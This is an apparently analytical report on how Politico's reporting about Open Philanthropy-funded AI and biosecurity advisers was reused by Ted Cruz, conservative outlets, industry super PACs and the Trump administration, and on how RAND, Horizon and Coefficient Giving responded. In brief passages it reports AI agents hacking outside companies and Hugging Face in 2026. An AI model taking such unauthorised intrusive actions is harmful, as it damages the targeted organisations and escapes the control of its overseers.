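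Cruz also contradicted himself about money in the letter, writing that the IPA let agencies obtain talent "at no cost" and then complaining that NSF had asked Congress for funds to help support 1,630 IPA positions. The Government Accountability Office had found that agencies usually reimbursed the home organisation.

No agency's answer appears to have become public. Axios predicted a lengthy investigation if Republicans won back the Senate that November. They did, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, when his party also took control of the agencies. He could probably have obtained the lists he had asked for within weeks. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 and quoted his letters, but it got its documents through the Freedom of Information Act. Cruz's office did not respond to its questions.

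### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, RAND's president, on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in drafting Biden's order and to name everyone who had worked on it. He also asked which people at RAND had been paid for their work by another organisation. The answer would have covered any Horizon fellows and might have shown who paid for the time spent on the drafts. RAND's reply, if it sent one, does not appear to be public either.

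The letter relies heavily on Bordelon's articles of December 2023 and February 2024. Some of it follows them closely, and Cruz included RAND's more modest account of its role. Other claims go further than the reporting. Cruz wrote, for instance, that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help in drafting the order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) quotes Matheny as saying that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action. He said this at an internal meeting, not in public.

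| What Cruz wrote to RAND | What his sources and other records support |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI | Bordelon wrote in February 2024 that it had "close ties to the AI industry" and that Moskovitz financed it |
| Matheny "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order | He told staff privately that RAND's analyses had "informed" it |
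| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risks | Gifts of $5.5 million and $10.5 million add up to this, but some of the money went to a graduate school and a China centre |
| Matheny is one of Anthropic's five trustees | He joined in September 2023 but reportedly stepped down that December |
| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | The Washington Examiner called it an advisory board |
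| Horizon places staff in agencies and think tanks | It also placed them in Congress |
| Section 4 of the order is a "plan to control speech" | Section 4 deals with safety tests, computing power, weapons and labels for AI-generated media, among other things |

The letter's most serious error is the phrase "charitable arm." A company's charitable arm spends the company's money. Open Philanthropy instead spent Moskovitz's money, and gave $30 million of it to OpenAI. The foundation did have conflicts of interest, including a seat on Anthropic's board, and an accurate letter could have made a reasonable case based on them.

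Politico's wording had made it easier to confuse Open Philanthropy with the AI industry. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon quoted the watchdog Tim Stretton as saying that "[the] AI [industry]" was inserting its staffers into Congress. Bordelon had added the bracketed word "industry". The same article accurately described Open Philanthropy as "tied to" leading AI firms. Nine months later, Cruz referred instead to "large AI technology companies", which his press office changed to "Big Tech". By September, the foundation was being described as a corporate subsidiary.

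Cruz's description of Horizon leaves out the placements that Bordelon had emphasised most, which were in Senate offices, two of them Republican. One fellow had joined the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican. Bordelon did not say which party that fellow worked for, but it may well have been the Democrats, who ran the committee at the time. Even so, Cruz could have begun his investigation of outside influence on AI policy with his own committee.

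Much of the letter is about censorship, which had little to do with Politico's series. Cruz argued that Biden's officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts and now saw AI rules as another way to restrict speech. He pointed to two Department of Homeland Security contracts that paid RAND to study false and misleading information. The government funded that work, so the contracts are not evidence about Open Philanthropy.

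### How the complaint changed sides

The most prominent critics in Bordelon's 2023 reporting wanted more regulation of AI. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased software, misinformation and threats to privacy. Venkatasubramanian had helped write the White House's blueprint for preventing algorithmic discrimination. Cruz thought regulators already focused far too much on these subjects, and in the NSF letter he called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" that officials used to justify policing AI.

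They could use the same reporting because they agreed about licensing. Raji had told Politico that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Conservatives and libertarians who disliked regulation in general readily repeated the argument that it would help big companies. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, retold Bordelon's story, including Raji's quotation. When Cruz later wrote about an "anti-competitive agenda", he repeated her concern about monopoly but left out the rules she wanted.

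Biden's order probably sped this up. Bordelon's October article described a network advising both parties, but in December he linked RAND to a Democratic president's signature AI policy. Anyone who wanted to repeal the order could now attack the people who had helped with it by accusing them of serving a billionaire's movement.

IBM and Meta, which wanted lighter rules, led a loose lobbying campaign against the AI safety groups in 2024, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who a year earlier had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, told Politico that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop, a reasonable request that also suited the lobbyists.

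Some of the original critics welcomed Congress's interest at first. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that the House letter showed growing awareness of ideology "wrapped up in scientific language". That was a fair reading of the House letter, which was bipartisan and asked for better measurements, but it would be hard to read Cruz's letters the same way.

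### The Washington Examiner's reports

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, revived the Horizon story in November 2025. By then the main issue was export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support them, but so do many national security conservatives.

The Washington Examiner reported that one Horizon fellow had worked in support of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and that another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had worked on it. As in 2023, the evidence showed that fellows had access to lawmakers but did not show that they had written anything.

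The Examiner counted nine fellows that Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also recruited some Horizon fellows. These figures do not fit Cruz's account of a scheme to staff a Democratic administration, but they are compatible with Stretton's objection, which was not about party. The Examiner reprinted his 2023 quotation, including the bracketed "industry".

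Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that host organisations alone decided what fellows did. Someone close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views. The Examiner also noted that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing overly burdensome regulation.

The Examiner's April 2026 report was about Ben Buchanan, the CSET researcher whom Matheny had brought into the Biden White House. It connected him to Anthropic indirectly. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and, through Open Philanthropy, paid for nearly all of CSET. Buchanan helped restrict chip exports, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

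Every step of this is documented, but the steps don't establish a motive. Anthropic's letter came in 2025, after Buchanan had done the work, so it is weak evidence of why he did it. There were plenty of reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military that had nothing to do with Anthropic's share price. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that America, rather than China, led the world in AI. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. If so, the Examiner objected much more to the people Matheny had hired than to the law he used to hire them.

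### The AI industry's campaigns

By 2026 parts of the AI industry were making the accusation themselves, partly through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were calling AI safety advocates "doomers" and accusing them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

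The supposed beneficiary had changed. In 2023 the critics in Bordelon's reporting thought licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2024 Cruz thought the AI order would help Big Tech. Now OpenAI's allies were among the accusers, and Anthropic was the only company left under suspicion. This weakens Cruz's theory, because some of the biggest AI companies were spending money to defeat the people who supposedly worked for them. The narrower suspicion about Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because Moskovitz did invest in it early and it did support more regulation than its rivals. Anthropic answered that good governance required more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

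The newsletter Obsolete examined the links between Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and a super PAC called Leading the Future. It quoted a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee who said it was a mistake to equate the super PAC with the company's policy team, because the two held opposite views on some issues. It is fair to distinguish an executive's money from his employer's. Cruz failed to make a similar distinction when he treated Moskovitz's foundation as part of companies that Moskovitz had only invested in or given money to.

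Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates were not trying to help AI companies by raising the alarm. But he conceded there was a real risk that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Kokotajlo, who had no interest in discrediting the movement, was expressing a worry close to Raji's in 2023.

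Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit working on fairness and accountability in AI, thought all the money had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. People with her priorities had supplied much of the original criticism but gained very little from its success.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

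In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development after AI agents hacked into outside companies. President Trump replied that fears of AI were a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Axios). Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

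The post was part of a wider effort. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. They saw the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration's stated reason was that regulation would let China win the AI race.

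A memo that circulated in the White House that month contains the fullest version of the case. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser outside the White House had written it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and that it put foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's work on animal welfare. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei has said he is not a member, and his sister Daniela has said she does not identify with the term.

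Some of this comes from the Politico series. The memo's section "The Anthropic knot" emphasized Daniela Amodei's marriage to a former head of a philanthropy that funds AI safety, which Bordelon had reported in October 2023. In 2023, critics in Bordelon's reporting said that advisers were hiding their loyalties, so officials could not judge their advice properly. Disclosing every grant and friendship could have satisfied those critics, but it would not have satisfied Hegseth in 2026, because the administration by then objected to the loyalties themselves.

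Hostility came from Democrats and the left as well as from Trump's side. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy. And it's dangerous." In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. It's difficult to see how both sides could be right about whom the movement serves, since Trump's side accused it of undermining American business and the left accused it of excusing the owners.

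Sympathisers answered that the critics had picked out the movement's strangest members. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, wrote that the movement's recommended charities had saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children, and that many members, even among those who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. These points are a good reply to a memo about shrimp, but they have little bearing on the older question of who was advising Congress and who was paying them.

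### How much of this was about biosecurity?

Politicians made very little use of the reporting on biosecurity, though Bordelon had covered the subject at some length. *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* described biosecurity staff as well as AI staff in congressional offices, and quoted researchers who thought effective altruism's money was skewing the debate on both subjects. The six House members came closer to that complaint than other politicians did, in a footnote.

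Cruz did not mention biosecurity in his letter to NSF. In his letter to RAND, he summarised the rules on "dual-use foundation models" but left out the weapons that came first in the order's definition. His $16 million figure also excludes the one gift specifically for biosecurity, the $10 million of May 2023. The Examiner's 2025 article mentions the subject only in a phrase about the fellow who had studied whether export controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks", and the 2026 article is about chips. The attacks that Scribner, Curi and Caputo, and Nolan and Forlini quoted were about runaway AI, competition with China, animals and Anthropic.

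The most likely explanation is that attacking biosecurity didn't help the people making the attacks. They wanted to stop AI licences, loosen controls on chips or weaken Anthropic, and voters who dismiss the idea of robots taking over may still take an engineered virus seriously. Attacking biosecurity would also have been awkward for the administration, which had revived some ideas from Biden's order.

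The biosecurity researchers who had complained to Politico got no hearing. A committee could have asked Johns Hopkins for the records that would test Nancy Connell's account. Cruz instead sent his questions to four agencies and RAND, none of which could settle her complaint.

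## What did the criticised organisations change, and did they keep their influence?

By September 2026, when the Pentagon posted about "Americanism", several people in Bordelon's articles had given up formal ties to Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had a new name. The main changes were these:

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Link to the press criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny of RAND left the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board | To prevent conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work | Plausible |
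| May 2024 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left Anthropic's board | To focus on his work at the foundation | Possible, but unsupported |
| Early 2025 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle | To reinvest returns in philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict | Partly stated |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving | To show that it works with many donors | Unsupported |
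| November 2025 | Horizon emphasised the political range of its donors | None; it was answering a reporter | Direct, though the reporter was not Bordelon |

### Ties to Anthropic

Matheny's departure from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust came soonest after the reporting. Trustees serve one-year terms (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*), and he left about three months into his. In a later note, quoted by a commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Anthropic wrote that he had left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

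RAND had defended his seat to Bordelon in October, and the publicity may have changed minds there. But RAND had also just helped with an executive order that would regulate Anthropic, which was a good reason for him to leave even without press attention. Anthropic gave only the month he left, so he may have gone before Politico's article about the order appeared on 16 December.

Another think-tank leader, Richard Fontaine, who ran CNAS, joined the trust in 2025. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's essay listed him in 2026 as one of three remaining trustees. Open Philanthropy had also funded CNAS, though it gave much less than it gave RAND.

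Muehlhauser's resignation from Anthropic's board removed Open Philanthropy's clearest conflict of interest, because he had recommended grants to think tanks while holding the seat. One commenter guessed that the foundation wanted to distance itself from the company, but thought giving up the seat was "a bad call". People who want safety-minded outsiders to watch Anthropic closely may well agree. The foundation looked more independent after the resignation, but it had given up a vote on how the company behaves.

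Tuna came nearest to acknowledging the criticism. She told Forbes that she and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic stake to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth about $500 million, a figure also given in Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). She did not mention Politico, and others had raised the same conflict.

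The transfer was a stronger commitment than Moskovitz's earlier promise to give away his returns, because a promise is easier to break. But it left the couple's philanthropy with an interest in the company's success.

### The new name and the new donors

*The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving because outsiders wrongly saw it as synonymous with Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and often confused it with better-known organisations. Its leaders had debated a new name in February 2025, and they did not give press criticism as a reason. Their explanation is credible because, according to Forbes, other billionaires had committed more than $200 million to the organisation's initiatives that year, though a sceptic might suspect that a foundation under attack wanted a fresh start.

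Most of the outside money Coefficient has described was for lead poisoning, economic growth and global health. The new name is therefore weak evidence of who pays for advice on AI and biosecurity.

Coefficient Giving's new website may even make the money harder to follow. The "Open" in its old name stood partly for an unusual level of transparency, which the organisation wrote "didn't scale well". Reporters had relied on the old grant pages. Each fund now shows its own featured grants, in place of one central database, and lists only donors who agree to be named. Anyone who thought in 2023 that the network was too hard to trace would see this as a step backwards.

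Horizon's donors are also difficult to identify. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors". Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list 11 funders, who gave $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. The three largest were Good Ventures, with $11.8 million (39%), the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $6.5 million.

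Both intermediaries manage donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend grants. Filings name only the organisation that manages the account, so a recipient's supporters can stay anonymous. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna also give through such funds. Their share of Horizon's recorded grants could therefore be as low as 39%, or about 86% if all the money from the two intermediaries was theirs. Horizon's statement about "many donors" did not include the share Bordelon had asked for in 2023.

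Coefficient did address the complaint that too much depended on one donor. In October 2025 it conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked others to help "correct our blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

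Anthropic's staff are the most likely new donors. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of two main vehicles expected to handle the donations.

This would reduce the field's dependence on one couple, but it might not correct many blind spots, because the new donors often share the couple's outlook. It would also make the financial objection much stronger than it was in 2023, because an adviser paid by Anthropic's founders would have a more obvious conflict of interest than one paid by an early investor. Some organisations have prepared for this. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies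 or their executives, while the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

None of these changes, including a trustee's resignation from an AI company, addressed the complaints from biosecurity researchers. Nancy Connell had objected to pressure inside a grant-funded centre, and Filippa Lentzos had objected to one donor's power over a small field.

### Did Congress stop listening?

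The best evidence that the advisers lost influence is Politico's 2024 article on the lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. By then Ted Lieu had become less enthusiastic about regulation, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path". Todd Young had hosted a Horizon fellow, but if the fellowship was meant to turn senators into advocates of strict rules, it failed in his case. He told Politico that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models.

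But these politicians were losing interest in a policy, and none of them said they had stopped trusting an adviser because of a grant. Politico attributed this loss of interest to months of lobbying by companies that opposed strict rules. The articles about Open Philanthropy may have helped those companies by making their opponents look suspect, but nobody quoted in the 2024 article said so.

The retreat did not last, either. In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Trump-endorsed Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another that would require them to be able to shut down their models. Irwin reported on both bills in Transformer (*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, 2026). Moran denied that he was nudging his party and said that lawmakers made up their own minds.

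In a 2024 blog post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, wrote that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" after ChatGPT appeared. A foundation has an interest in believing that its grants worked, so his claim is poor evidence of how much they achieved, but it does show that he considered influence on policy a success and was willing to say so in public.

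### Horizon's later fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew after the articles. Its first group had 15 fellows. By the time it advertised a job with a February 2026 deadline, it had placed more than 80 since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to the advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

The Examiner's count of nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices is weaker evidence, because it includes placements from before October 2023. Senator Jim Banks, a conservative Republican with no evident sympathy for effective altruism, is a better example. He was hosting a fellow in 2025, more than a year after Politico described the programme.

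Horizon had also built links with conservatives. In 2026 it ran a workshop on AI policy with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Past participants had gone on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and to Horizon's own programmes, according to Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026). Horizon probably needed these links. About 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left in a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cited, so a fellowship that recruited only inside the movement would have struggled to staff Republican offices.

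Biosecurity remained part of the programme. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate in biological threats and infectious diseases who was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, in June 2025 and then move to the executive branch under Trump.

Some fellows stayed in government. The two whose work on export controls the Washington Examiner described both received offers to continue, and the paper reported that many others did too. Critics could see this as a way for a donor's influence to continue after the payments end. It is also normal for such programmes, because an office that has trained someone for a year will often want to keep them. TechCongress, the older fellowship that Zwetsloot had cited as a precedent, has placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill, and 30 had become full-time congressional staff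 before another five joined them in 2025, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

In the summer of 2026 Horizon started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced specialists into federal offices quickly. It announced the programme in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, its guide to the agencies with new duties under two presidential directives. The guide also advertises a separate Horizon fellowship for the Energy Department's AI programme and an upcoming interview with Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management. An organisation the administration had shut out would be unlikely to get that interview. Opportunity Desk gave 22 July as the deadline for the rapid response programme, so these announcements came before the Pentagon's attack on effective altruism. They do not show how many fellows the agencies accepted.

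Horizon's growth is stronger evidence that congressional offices wanted its specialists than that they trusted Horizon. In October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin, and Moran was about to hire the first. Members' own aides usually got their technical knowledge from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. An office that relies on others for technical knowledge may accept a free specialist without much confidence in the sponsor.

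Three years of articles and speeches about "doomers" had evidently not made such jobs disreputable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for a fellowship on AI safety policy that includes biosecurity.

### Biosecurity policy under Trump

Some of the advisers' biosecurity proposals survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which suggests the advisers may have kept some influence. Trump gave officials until August 2025 to replace a Biden-era policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that check both the genetic sequence and the customer. RAND's Jeff Alstott had asked the Senate for similar checks in 2023.

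But support for screening extended beyond Alstott's circle. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that experts widely regard screening as a basic defence. The administration had also embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and officials who believe that don't need a foundation to persuade them that research can be dangerous.

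Shared conclusions don't show that the advisers influenced the order or the plan. That would require evidence of whom the White House consulted. The article does link two parties from the earlier dispute to the White House. OpenAI had briefed the administration on its models' biological abilities, and in July 2025 it hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters. RAND had a more modest connection through a part-time employee, who was among the few people working on biosecurity at the White House.

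The results were poor, whoever was responsible for them. The revised screening policy was more than a year late. A White House official called the old policy inadequate and technically limited, and said the administration was strengthening it. The advisers' supporters could fairly say that their ideas had survived a hostile change of government, though mostly in principle until the revised policy appeared.

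### The biodefence cuts

The same article describes large losses of expertise. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, according to three anonymous former officials. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The White House removed the whole staff of its pandemic office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. Two former officials said the National Security Council's health security unit had also closed.

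Spending fell much less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, although the administration proposed further cuts. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He had an obvious interest in defending his old office, but the anonymous officials, three of whom had served under both presidents, gave a similar account.

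There is no good evidence that the controversy over Open Philanthropy caused any of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the losses to general cuts and reorganisations, which also hit public health and science. The administration's loud campaign against effective altruism came more than a year after the team began to shrink. A RAND employee also stayed in place, which would be odd if the administration had been purging the foundation's network.

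The cuts may instead have helped the people Bordelon wrote about. Besides the RAND part-timer, the remaining staff included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The article does not name the fellow's programme, so the fellow may have had no connection to Horizon. Still, a White House that loses its own specialists has to borrow more of them. Zwetsloot had hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary, but in biosecurity the government's need for them was growing.

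### Public concern about AI

The administration's attacks on effective altruism did not visibly reassure the public. In September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

One poll cannot show that the campaign backfired. The Pentagon's post appeared in the middle of the month, and Nolan and Forlini published their article on the 23rd, so the campaign had hardly had time to change opinions. Concern could also have risen because of other events, even if the attacks on effective altruism persuaded some people. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just issued loud warnings of their own.

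The poll is also a poor measure of the advisers' standing. A voter can fear AI without having heard of RAND, or can dislike effective altruists and still think they are right about the danger. The administration seems to have assumed that discrediting the movement would discredit the fear, but by 2026 many people feared AI for reasons that had not come from a think tank.

### Why the effect of the articles is hard to isolate

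Three larger changes followed Politico's series, and their effects differed. Trump's election would have hurt anyone associated with Biden's AI order, even if Bordelon had never written about RAND. The technology companies' lobbying weakened support for licences. The third change was that AI models became much more capable. The administration had spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI, but in spring 2026 new models proved able to break into computer networks, and officials began to accept the kind of oversight they had rejected.

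Better AI models probably explain most of the advisers' recovery, and they could easily hide damage from the articles. If demand for AI specialists in Washington doubled, but a fifth of the offices that would have taken a Horizon fellow refused one because of bad publicity, Horizon's placements would still rise by 60%.

Comparing Horizon with TechCongress could help show whether the publicity hurt Horizon. TechCongress served many of the same congressional offices and faced the same growth in demand, but Bordelon's first article mentioned it only as a precedent. If the publicity hurt Horizon, its congressional placements should have grown more slowly than TechCongress's after October 2023. The totals the two organisations have published are not broken down by year, so they can't show whether this happened. Even yearly figures would need careful interpretation, because Horizon also places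 people in agencies and think tanks and could have moved fellows there if congressional offices lost interest.

Neither set of figures would show whether offices that kept taking fellows began to trust them less. One way to find out would be to survey congressional staff, giving half of them a biosecurity briefing that named the funder and the other half the same briefing without the name. If both groups gave the advice equal weight, the critics would have been wrong that disclosure would change how officials used it.
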